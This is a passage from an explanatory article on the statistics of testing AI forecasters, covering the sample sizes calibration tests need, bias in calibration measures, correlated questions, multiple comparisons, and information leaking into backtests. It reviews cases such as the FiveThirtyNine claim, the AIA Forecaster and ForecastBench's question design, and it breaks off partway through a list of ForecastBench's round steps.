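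For a whole reliability diagram, Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend drawing a consistency band. A computer simulates an outcome for every question as if the stated probabilities were right, redraws the diagram, and repeats this many times. The band covers the middle 90% of the resulting curves, so a real curve that leaves it is hard to explain by chance. The method assumes that the questions are independent.

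### Detecting a gap of a given size

An evaluator can work out in advance how many forecasts a test needs. Suppose the forecaster says 80%, the true frequency is 70%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of noticing (the test's "power"). The usual two-sided 5% test rejects calibration when the observed frequency is more than 1.96 standard errors from 80%. The observed frequency will centre on 70%, and to fall below the cutoff four times in five, that centre must lie 0.84 of its own standard errors below it. The ten-point gap therefore has to cover both distances:

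$$0.10=\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}+0.84\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}}{\sqrt n},$$

which gives *n* ≈ 137. With 50 forecasts, the test would miss the problem more than half the time.

Smaller gaps take many more forecasts to detect, about 530 if the true frequency is 75% and about 3,200 if it is 78%. These numbers are for a single stated probability. An evaluator who wants the same chance of noticing a ten-point gap in each of ten equal bins needs about 1,400 forecasts in all.

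Medical researchers have long used a rule of thumb instead. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes and recommended at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) show how much uncertainty this leaves. They took a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, assumed it was perfectly calibrated, and simulated 100 validation studies at each of several sizes.

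| Patients | Events | Spread of the calibration curves over most of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20–25 points |
| 466 | 200 | 15–20 points |
| 949 | 408 | 5–15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5–10 points |

With only 100 patients, the observed frequency at a predicted risk of 90% ranged from about 60% to 100%. Riley and colleagues settled on 949 patients, the number needed to estimate the calibration slope with a 95% interval 0.3 wide. Estimating discrimination to their chosen precision required only 347. If the predicted risks are bunched closely together, the slope is harder to estimate and the study has to be larger. This is one reason *External validation of clinical prediction models* recommends simulating each case rather than counting events.

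### Comparing two forecasters

Two forecasters who answer the same questions share much of their luck, and taking the difference between their scores on each question removes it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, work this out for an AI forecaster competing with a market price. Let the market say *b* and the AI say *x*, and let *y* be the outcome. The AI's advantage in Brier score on that question is

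$$(b-y)^2-(x-y)^2=b^2-x^2-2y(b-x).$$

Only the last term depends on the outcome, so if the event's true chance is *q*, the variance of the advantage is $4q(1-q)(b-x)^2$. If *q* is 50% and the AI and the market disagree by 15 points, the standard deviation is 0.15. A one-sided test, which checks only whether the AI beats the market, then needs about 350 questions to detect an average advantage of 0.02 and about 1,400 to detect 0.01. A two-sided test needs about 440 questions to detect an advantage of 0.02.

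An advantage of 0.02 is a generous assumption. If the AI's probabilities were exactly right and differed from the market's by 15 points, its advantage would be only 0.15², or 0.0225, per question. In a simulation by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, three agents whose forecasts were based on the true probabilities beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, and none of these differences was statistically significant after about 350 forecasts.

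### Why small samples exaggerate calibration error

A calibrated forecaster's observed frequencies are sometimes above its forecast probabilities and sometimes below them, and over many samples these deviations cancel. But measures such as the expected calibration error and the integrated calibration index (ICI) ignore the direction of the deviations, so they add up. The measured error is almost always above zero, even when the true error is zero.

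Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding, because taking the absolute value folds the negative half of the distribution onto the positive half. If the true gap is *e* and its estimate is normally distributed around *e* with standard error σ, the average absolute gap is

$$\mu(e,\sigma)=\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)+e\left[2\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{e}{\sigma}\right)-1\right],$$

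where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When *e* is zero this reduces to about 0.8σ. A calibrated forecaster with 20 forecasts at 80% will therefore seem to be off by about seven points on average, and one with 400 forecasts by 1.6 points. The bias fades as the true gap grows relative to the standard error. With 20 forecasts, a true gap of ten points looks like about twelve.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose two ways to remove the bias. The plug-in method calculates how much folding would inflate the gap if the observed gap were the true one, then subtracts that amount. The inversion method finds the true gap that would produce the observed one on average. If 14 of 20 events forecast at 80% happen, the observed gap is ten points, with a standard error of 10.2. The plug-in method lowers the gap to 8.2 points and inversion to 7.0. The plug-in method corrects too little here because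 the bias is greatest when the true gap is near zero, and the observed gap is usually larger than the true one.

Each method has a local and a global version. The local plug-in method sets any negative result along the calibration curve to zero, while the global one sets only the final average to zero if it is negative. Local inversion corrects each point separately. Global inversion shrinks the whole curve by a single factor, chosen so that the shrunken curve would produce the observed average error.

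They tried all four on data from a trial of 40,830 heart-attack patients. One model predicted death within 30 days from the records of 8,830 patients, and another used only 500 of those records. They then tested both models on random samples of the remaining 32,000 patients. Here are the average results, with the ICI in deaths per thousand patients:

| Patients in the test | 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
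|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-sample model, raw ICI | 13.0 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Large-sample model, global inversion | 6.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Small-sample model, raw ICI | 19.4 | 17.0 | 16.4 | 15.9 |
| Small-sample model, global inversion | 14.4 | 15.5 | 16.0 | 15.8 |

The large-sample model's raw error was 13.0 with 500 patients, three times its error with 32,000, although the model itself had not changed. A perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 12.0 with 500 patients, so nearly all of that error was noise. Global inversion removed the most bias for this model, but it can't recover information that a small sample lacks. In simulations with miscalibrated models, its typical distance from the true ICI ranged from 7% smaller than the raw estimate's to 10% larger, depending on the smoothing method.

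Squared measures have the same bias but are easier to correct. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) analyses a correction from meteorology that subtracts $f_k(1-f_k)/(n_k-1)$ from each bin's squared gap, where $f_k$ is the observed frequency in the bin and $n_k$ is the number of forecasts. In the 100-forecast example, this lowers the estimated miscalibration from 0.0100 to 0.0057, so over 40% of the original figure was probably noise. The uncorrected bias grows with the number of bins, because each bin adds its own noise. With very few bins, though, opposite errors can cancel and hide miscalibration. Using the 15 bins common in machine learning, Kumar and colleagues measured a calibration error of about 0.02 for an image classifier whose real error was at least twice that.

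### Small subgroups look worse than they are

Taking the absolute value of the gap also distorts comparisons between subject areas or groups of people. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system has made 400 finance forecasts and 20 health forecasts, all at 80%. Its expected absolute gap is 1.6 percentage points in finance and seven in health, so a reader of the raw figures would conclude that the system is worse at health questions.

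In medicine, sample size affects judgements about fairness. Sadatsafavi and colleagues cite a comparison in which the smallest racial or ethnic group was less than a tenth the size of the largest. If the model were calibrated for both groups, noise alone would make the smaller group's apparent error more than three times the larger group's. But models often do perform worse for small groups, because developers had less data about them, and the raw figures don't show how much of the difference is noise. Evaluators should correct each group's figure for noise and give its margin of error.

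Picking the worst subgroup adds a further bias. Dai and colleagues tested a subgroup measure that takes the largest error across about 50 overlapping groups and ten probability bins, which helps explain why it gave nonzero errors even for the true probabilities. These errors shrank as the samples grew.

### Questions that share their surprises

The calculations so far treat every question as a separate piece of evidence. But if the polls underestimate a candidate in Wisconsin, they will probably do so in Michigan too, and a forecaster who trusted them will be wrong about both. Statisticians express this as a correlation ρ between outcomes in the same group, after allowing for the forecasts. When *n* questions come in groups of *m*, the effective sample size is

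$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The denominator is the "design effect", which *GYROval* (2026) credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. For 200 questions in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 questions count as about 54 independent ones. With the same grouping and correlation, the test that needed 137 independent forecasts needs about 510. Weak correlation also matters when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 reduce the effective sample to 29% of its nominal size.

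Adding more questions about the same event soon stops helping. However large a group becomes, it never counts for more than 1/ρ independent questions, which is 3.3 when ρ is 0.3. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, make this point about forecasts for individual states. With *N* states, *T* elections and a variance of σ² for each result, the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy is

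$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{NT}+\frac{\sigma^2\rho}{T}.$$

Adding more states shrinks the first term but not the second, which shrinks only with more elections. The United States holds one presidential election every four years.

Grimmer and colleagues calculate that a forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time would need 24 presidential elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. State results help somewhat. In a simulation, state-level Brier scores separated a forecast that was correct by construction from four rivals after 14 to 22 elections. Grimmer and colleagues assumed that elections work the same way for centuries, so even these figures are optimistic. They also argue that a forecaster's success in congressional races or sport need not carry over to presidential elections.

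AI benchmarks have the same problem when their questions come from templates. *DiagnosticIQ*, a 2026 test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and answers within a rule have a correlation of about 0.9. *DiagnosticIQ* puts the effective sample size at about 130, which widens the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points. The test could not distinguish the three leading models, whose main scores were within one point of each other.

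Evaluators can estimate the effect of correlation from the data with clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for tests of language models. The standard error stays the same if results within each group are uncorrelated, and rises to what it would be with one observation per group if they are perfectly correlated. But the method needs many groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time will do so 8–12% of the time. The example of 200 questions in 20 groups falls in that range, as do most single-topic forecasting tests. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

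### Rare events

Suppose a system gives 100 independent events a 1% chance each and none of them happens. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of that would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The record therefore rules out rates much above 3%, but not a rate of 2%, which is double the system's forecast. In general, when none of *n* events happens, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

The stakes are often highest for such forecasts. A user who should act whenever the risk exceeds 2% can't tell from this record whether they can safely ignore the system's 1% forecasts. Distinguishing a true rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 1,000 forecasts, and more if the events tend to happen together, as bank failures do. Forecasts of 0.1% are even harder to check, since it takes about 300 of them without an event just to rule out a rate of 1%.

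A single unlikely event happening is also weak evidence that a forecaster is miscalibrated. A calibrated forecaster who gives 100 events a 1% chance each will see at least two of them happen about a quarter of the time.

### Ranking many systems

If 20 calibrated systems each take an independent test with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one fails. A company can benefit from the same effect by testing 20 versions of a system and publishing the best result. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's simulation, an AI's advantage over the market had a standard error of about 0.0036 after 350 questions. If 20 versions had no real advantage and their errors were independent, the best would appear to beat the market by about 0.007 on average.

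The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) scored experts on two forecasting questions and looked for correlations between these scores and all their other survey answers. Several correlations looked significant, one with a p-value of 0.009, meaning chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong 0.9% of the time. None had a p-value below the corrected threshold of 0.001.

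Bonferroni guards against even one false positive, so it misses many real differences. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed limiting the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. To keep that share to 5%, an evaluator sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *i* with 0.05 × *i*/*m*. The evaluator finds the last p-value that is within its limit and accepts it along with all the smaller ones. Here are ten invented comparisons with a market:

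| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Limit | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.050 |

Six results would be significant without correction, four with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, and two with Bonferroni. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

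Any correction for multiple comparisons has to include every comparison the evaluator made. Ranking 20 systems involves 190 pairs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every pair, so a user can't count only the interesting ones. No formula can correct for versions or question sets that a company tried and never disclosed.

### "Not significantly different" does not mean equal

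A test with few questions can miss a real difference between forecasters. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov list a well-known result, based on 31 questions, in which 12 language models together were statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of human forecasters. By their formula, a test of that size would miss a Brier score difference of 0.04 more than half the time. The gap between superforecasters and the general public on ForecastBench, a live benchmark for AI forecasters, was even smaller, at 0.025.

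*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether deliberation improves language models' forecasts under different conditions on the same 202 questions. When different models shared the same information, deliberation lowered the logarithmic score by 0.020, a significant improvement (p = 0.017). When each model had different information, the improvement was slightly larger, 0.022, but not significant (p = 0.18), because the results varied twice as much. The 95% interval for the second case runs from a useful gain of 0.055 to a small loss of 0.011.

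To show that two forecasters are equally good, an evaluator has to decide beforehand on the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole margin of error lies within that limit. If the limit is a Brier difference of 0.01 and the forecasters typically disagree by 15 percentage points, this takes about 1,900 questions, even when they are equally good. Claims of calibration also need many forecasts. Showing that events given an 80% chance happen between 75% and 85% of the time takes about 550 independent forecasts at that probability. A system with only 20 such forecasts can pass an ordinary calibration test even if just 14 of the events happen.

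## Can a forecaster be tested on events that have already happened?

A live test, in which forecasters answer questions before anyone knows the outcomes, can take months or years. By the time the last question resolves, the developers may have replaced the system. So they often run a backtest instead, in which they give the system questions that have already resolved, try to limit it to information from before a set date, and score the answers immediately.

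In a test on past events, a poor forecaster can look excellent if information about the outcomes reaches it. Researchers call this leakage. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) trace leaks to the choice of questions, the search tool and the model's training data. They also point out that an AI can match human forecasters by finding and copying their forecasts.

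### Questions that give away the answer

In a backtest, the fact that a question's answer is already known can reveal what the answer is. If a visitor from 2035 asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040, and already knows the answer, it must be "yes", because "no" would not be certain until 2040. The same flaw affects a backtest run in 2025 that includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer that could be known in 2025 was "no".

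Paleka and colleagues found questions in published datasets whose answers could be inferred from when they resolved. One set, from a 2024 paper by Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, contains only questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One is whether Sudan will experience a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved that early only if the answer was "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had this problem, as did at least 10% in a set by Tao, Jin and colleagues.

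Questions that developers write afterwards from news reports can be worse, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One question in a set by Hui Dai, Ryan Teehan and Mengye Ren asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the set are this over-specific, though they say this is a subjective judgement. They also trained a small language model from 2021 to predict the answers from the wording of the questions alone. It got over 80% of the yes/no questions right, where guessing would get 50%. On questions from Metaculus and from Manifold, another forecasting platform, the same method got 55% and 59%.

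Testers can fix the first problem by using a question only if every possible answer could be known by the date of the test. This leaves fewer questions, and it doesn't remove those that nobody would have asked in advance.

### Search tools that return later information

AI forecasters usually need to search for news, so developers set the search engine to return only pages from before the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked how well this works. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments, fetched about 100 pages for each through Google's date filter, and did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model then rated each page for leaks. Its ratings matched those of human annotators on 76% of 134 sampled pages, and most of the rest differed by one level.

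| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any information from after the cutoff | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

A forecaster that reads ten pages instead of 100 would meet fewer leaks, but the filters clearly fail often. The causes vary:

- Publishers update old pages. A missile database first published in 2017 listed North Korean launches up to 2023.
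- Old articles carry new links. A 2016 article had a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023, which settled the question.
- Dates on pages can be wrong. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- Silence can be informative. A CNN timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 included no war, so a reader could infer that none had broken out by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues tested how much this matters by having the model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025, giving it different pages each time.

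| Pages given to the model | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with major leaks or the answer | 0.108 |
| Only pages revealing the answer | 0.129 |

The model did barely better with clean pages than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, but with leaked pages it would have looked like a strong forecaster. The experiment shows the effect at its largest, because all 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model saw the leaked pages without the clean ones that would normally appear alongside them.

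Using frozen copies of old pages would keep out later edits, but today's search engines would still determine which copies appear. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently showed results about the city's virology institute. Removing pages that reveal the outcome can also make a forecaster look better than it is. If an article originally pointed towards the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it, a filter that discards the updated article also removes evidence that would have misled the forecaster at the time.

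Checking a system's reasoning catches some of the leaked information that date filters miss. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split each explanation into claims and established when each claim first became public. They weighted each claim by how much it changed the forecast, averaged over many combinations of the other claims. On 827 questions that resolved after the models' training ended, three models with date-filtered search drew 17–19% of the reasoning behind their forecasts from leaked information. That share fell to 3–4% when a second process rejected leaked claims and made the system search again. Without search, it was below 1%.

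### Training data and copied forecasts

A model may also have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date for each model as guidance for users, but they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of their meeting, 15 November. They could not confirm that the model had learned the date in training, because newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting by October and it might have guessed.

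Asking a model what it knows is a poor safeguard against testing it on events it already knows about. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares models' claims about their knowledge of finance with their recall of dated facts. The hidden instructions that developers add to a model can also reveal events after its training cutoff. Those for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's stated cutoff. If the instructions stay fixed, the safest cutoff to use for testing is the model's release date, since the model cannot have trained on anything later.

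An AI can also score well by copying other people's forecasts, even if they don't reveal the outcome. People on the prediction market Manifold have been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. An AI that finds the market price can match the crowd without any forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every AI the crowd's forecast and measuring how much each one improves on it.

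### The FiveThirtyNine claim

On 8 September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. Its makers described it as "superhuman" in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The bot consisted of GPT-4o and a set of instructions. It searched for articles, summarised the facts, weighed reasons for and against the event, corrected for sensationalism in the news, and checked its first estimate before giving a final one.

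Phan and colleagues backtested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions. To keep it from seeing the outcomes, they relied on GPT-4o's stated cutoff of October 2023 and a date limit on the articles. The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, with a margin of error of 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd's was 87.0%. The crowd's figure is within that margin, so at best the result showed that the two were about equal.

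The announcement listed several limitations. The bot did poorly on very recent events and on questions about to resolve, it answered even invalid questions, and its probabilities were not always consistent. Phan and colleagues had not tested it on financial markets, and they warned that people might defer to it too readily.

Critics soon questioned both safeguards. One of the test questions asked whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A critic searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a date limit of 1 October 2023, and the first result was an article dated August 2022 that included updates from April 2024. The critic later found that the bot's code did check when a page was last updated, though such dates are often missing or wrong. Danny Halawi, who had led the 2024 paper on AI forecasting mentioned above, pointed out that GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson becoming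 Speaker of the House in late October 2023, which was the subject of a Metaculus question.

Halawi then ran the bot's own code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141. That gap of 0.054 is about as large as the one between the bot and a constant forecast of 50%. It is unlikely to be due to luck. Even if the bot and the crowd typically disagreed by 25 points, the formula in the previous section gives a standard error of only about 0.014 for 324 independent questions. Halawi's rerun was also a backtest with the same search method, so any leaks in it should have helped the bot. The rerun does not show how much of the original result came from leakage, because the first test used different questions and a different measure.

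FutureSearch, a company that disclosed it had a competing product, added that the bot had beaten the crowd only after its makers adjusted its probabilities, and suggested that a fair test would apply the same adjustment to the crowd. Users also found incoherent answers. One got a 35% chance that Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only 30% for before 2040, although the second period includes the first. A commenter on *AI Forecasting Bots Incoming*, a copy of the announcement on another forum, reported getting the same answers with and without the bot's sources.

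The authors defended their claim partly by explaining what they meant by "superhuman". They meant that the bot was about as accurate as a crowd, since crowds beat most individuals, not that it was better than people in every respect. They compared this to calling image classifiers superhuman on a standard test even though doctored images can fool them. This answers the complaint that the bot made silly mistakes, but not Halawi's result, in which the bot fell well short of the crowd.

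Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* called the bot's methodology "highly contested" and judged that AI did not yet match experienced forecasters. Metaculus offered to pay the running costs of any simple bot entered in a live tournament. In its tournament for the last quarter of 2024, the median professional forecast was more accurate than all 32 bots Metaculus compared with it. Today's AI forecasters are much stronger, so the episode is mainly useful as a lesson in testing.

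### Why scores before and after the cutoff cannot settle it

Evaluators often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, they suspect it has memorised outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that a model that has memorised nothing can also fail this check.

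Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd. The models' training data could not have included the outcomes, but it covered more of the background to the earlier events. This advantage, which Zhang and Stadie call recency, is legitimate, but it produces the same pattern as leakage.

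More data cannot separate the two. For events before the cutoff, the evaluator sees only

$$\text{measured error}=\text{honest error}-\text{leakage},$$

where the honest error is what the model would have scored using legitimate information. Suppose its Brier score is 0.12 before the cutoff and 0.18 after it. The model may have gained 0.06 from leakage, or it may simply have known more about the earlier period. The worst possible Brier score is 1, so from these scores alone the leakage could be anything from 0 to 0.88. Testing more questions makes the 0.12 more precise without narrowing that range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't clear the model either, because it might have done worse on the earlier questions without leaks.

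### Why a partial leak does most of the damage

A model need not remember an outcome clearly to benefit. Zhang and Stadie assume that a leak moves the forecast some fraction *w* of the way from the honest probability *p* to the outcome *y*, which is 1 or 0. The new forecast is $(1-w)p+wy$, so its distance from the outcome shrinks to $(1-w)$ times the original. The Brier score squares that distance, and the improvement is

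$$(p-y)^2-(1-w)^2(p-y)^2=w(2-w)(p-y)^2.$$

When *w* is one half, $w(2-w)$ is 0.75. Suppose the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, so the Brier score is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09. That drop is three-quarters of the improvement that full knowledge would bring. A leak that moves the forecast 30% of the way gives 51% of that improvement.

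The gain from leakage also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without it. A model that would have assigned 95% to an event that happened can gain almost nothing, while one that would have assigned 5% can gain a great deal. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on surprising events that the training data covered well. An average leakage rate across all questions can hide this effect.

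Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by leaking answers on purpose. They trained two copies of one language model on the same text, plus invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. Only one copy's reports gave the outcomes. One such report per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 reports by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. With 64 reports, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted most of these gains well but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of the reports.

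### How to measure leakage

Measuring leakage requires some evidence from outside the backtest, such as a reliable cutoff date. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from its training, whereas its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If its scores suddenly worsen at that date, that is a sign of leakage. This method measures leakage only near the cutoff, and it works less well if the date is wrong or if some outcomes were nearly certain before they became official.

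Another option is to compare the tested model with a control model that has not seen the outcomes but whose performance changes over time in the same way. Suppose the control's Brier score worsens from 0.15 to 0.19 over a period in which the tested model's worsens from 0.12 to 0.18. The control's change of 0.04 reflects recency, so leakage accounts for the other 0.02 of the tested model's change, and the tested model's corrected score for the earlier period is 0.14. The control need not be as accurate as the tested model, but a weak model is a bad control because its scores hardly change with recency. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in one model when they used a better-matched control, but their estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the old GPT-3.5-Turbo.

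In the planted-leak experiment, the method based on the cutoff date found the leak in the right place but estimated its effect at 0.052, about twice the true average of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model had also learned to favour "no", which made its later forecasts worse and widened the gap. Zhang and Stadie therefore treat such a jump as a sign of the total effect of contamination, not as the amount to subtract from a score.

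They then tested recent commercial models. The five they compared with a matched control had all looked suspicious on the simple before-and-after check, but none showed significant leakage after the correction. A separate test of four models at their own cutoffs also found no significant leakage. However, these tests could reliably detect only leaks of about 0.05 to 0.11 in Brier score. Leading forecasters often differ by 0.01 or less, so a leak far too small for these tests to detect could change their ranking.

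They did find one sign of leakage, in GPT-5.5. They compared its backtest with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's relative score worsened by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. The comparison had only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff, and a test against models from other companies showed a smaller worsening of 0.034, which was not statistically significant. On dated programming problems, where other researchers had already documented leakage, their method found it in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the expected dates.

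### The AIA Forecaster

The investment firm Bridgewater combined a large backtest with a small live test. Its system, described in *AIA Forecaster*, runs several AI agents that search and forecast independently. A supervising agent then searches for evidence to settle their disagreements. Because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, a formula then moves the combined probability further away from 50%.

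On 498 past questions from ForecastBench, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076 and superforecasters had 0.1110, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). On a harder set built from 322 prediction markets, with five forecasts for each, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106. A weighted average of the system's forecasts and the market price scored 0.106, so the forecasts contained some information that the market price lacked.

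The report includes an unusually thorough check for leaks. The developers used a language model to look for search results containing information from after the forecast date, and reviewed 502 results by hand. They estimated that 1.65% of results contained such information. For this check they ran the system without its consistency analysis and final formula, and it scored 0.1159 on ForecastBench. Removing every suspect forecast raised the score only to 0.1161, and replacing the forecasts on the most suspect questions with 50% raised it to 0.1166. Leaked search results therefore probably explain little of the ForecastBench score.

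The check found much more leakage when the developers put gpt-oss-120b into the same system. It appeared to beat all the other models on the prediction-market set, but 17% of its news searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions. The developers called its success a "mirage". A search tool that is fairly safe with one model may be unsafe with another that writes different queries or relies more on the results.

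The search audit could not rule out leaks from training. The report gives the training cutoff of the system's main model, OpenAI's o3, as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. Both dates come before the test questions. But a stricter rule uses the model's release date instead of its cutoff. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so under that rule any question that resolved earlier is suspect.

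The developers ran a live test by collecting forecasts on open markets over a week in August 2025. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price 0.1111. No outcome could have leaked, but the difference was not significant. If the system and the market typically disagreed by 15 points, a test of 64 questions would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.05 or more. The test also covered only markets that closed within 11 days of the first forecasts. It gives some evidence that the system works outside a backtest, but it is too small to show that the system matches the market, let alone that it matches superforecasters on questions that take longer to resolve.

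### What a backtest can support

Backtests are most useful for comparing versions of one system. If a developer changes only how the system combines its forecasts, and keeps the same model, search results and questions, much of the leakage will affect both versions equally. Comparisons between different models are less reliable, as the gpt-oss-120b result shows.

Leaks can also distort a backtest's measure of calibration. Suppose that, without leaks, a system would give 100 events a 60% chance each, and 60 of them happen. If leaks move every forecast halfway to the outcome, the 60 events that happen get 80% and the other 40 get 30%. All of the 80% forecasts come true and none of the 30% ones do, so the forecasts look too cautious. A developer who corrects for this by making them more extreme will miscalibrate a system that was well calibrated without the leaks. Bridgewater avoided fitting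 its correction to the test questions by taking the strength of the correction from earlier theoretical work.

Even without leaks, a backtest over a single period can reward a lucky gamble. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden coin toss that decides whether every coin in a long later series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. The honest forecast for each later coin is 50%, which has the best expected score, but if the series is long enough, the best actual score will almost certainly go to someone who always said 67% or always said 33%. Similarly, an AI that treats one side's victory in an election as certain may do very well or very badly on the next year's political questions. Testing on several separate periods makes such a gamble less likely to succeed.

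A claim about how accurate a system will be in use, or how it compares with people, needs stronger evidence. The cleanest backtest uses questions that opened after the model's release, with pages saved before the outcomes were known. Such questions are becoming scarcer because developers now release models sooner after their training cutoffs and replace them faster, which leaves less time for questions to open and resolve while a model is current. The remaining questions have short horizons, and good results on them may not carry over to longer ones. If developers updated their models' knowledge continuously, backtesting might become impossible.

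## Do results on live benchmarks carry over to the questions users ask?

A live benchmark avoids most leakage, but its organisers choose the questions, and they need many that will soon have clear answers. Users ask about whatever they have to decide. A benchmark score is useful to them only to the extent that the benchmark's questions resemble their own.

### How ForecastBench works

Most discussion of AI forecasters catching up with superforecasters stems from one live benchmark, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It releases 500 yes/no questions every two weeks.

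Half of the questions are dataset questions, which software writes by filling in templates from public data series. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give examples: whether the Philippines will have more riots over a certain 30 days than its recent average, and whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a world record a month later. Entrants forecast each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

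The other half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether the United States would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu before January 2026. Karger and colleagues chose questions with plenty of trading because these tend to be higher quality.

A round goes as follows:

1. Ten days before the deadline, the organisers fix the questions and record the current price of each market question.
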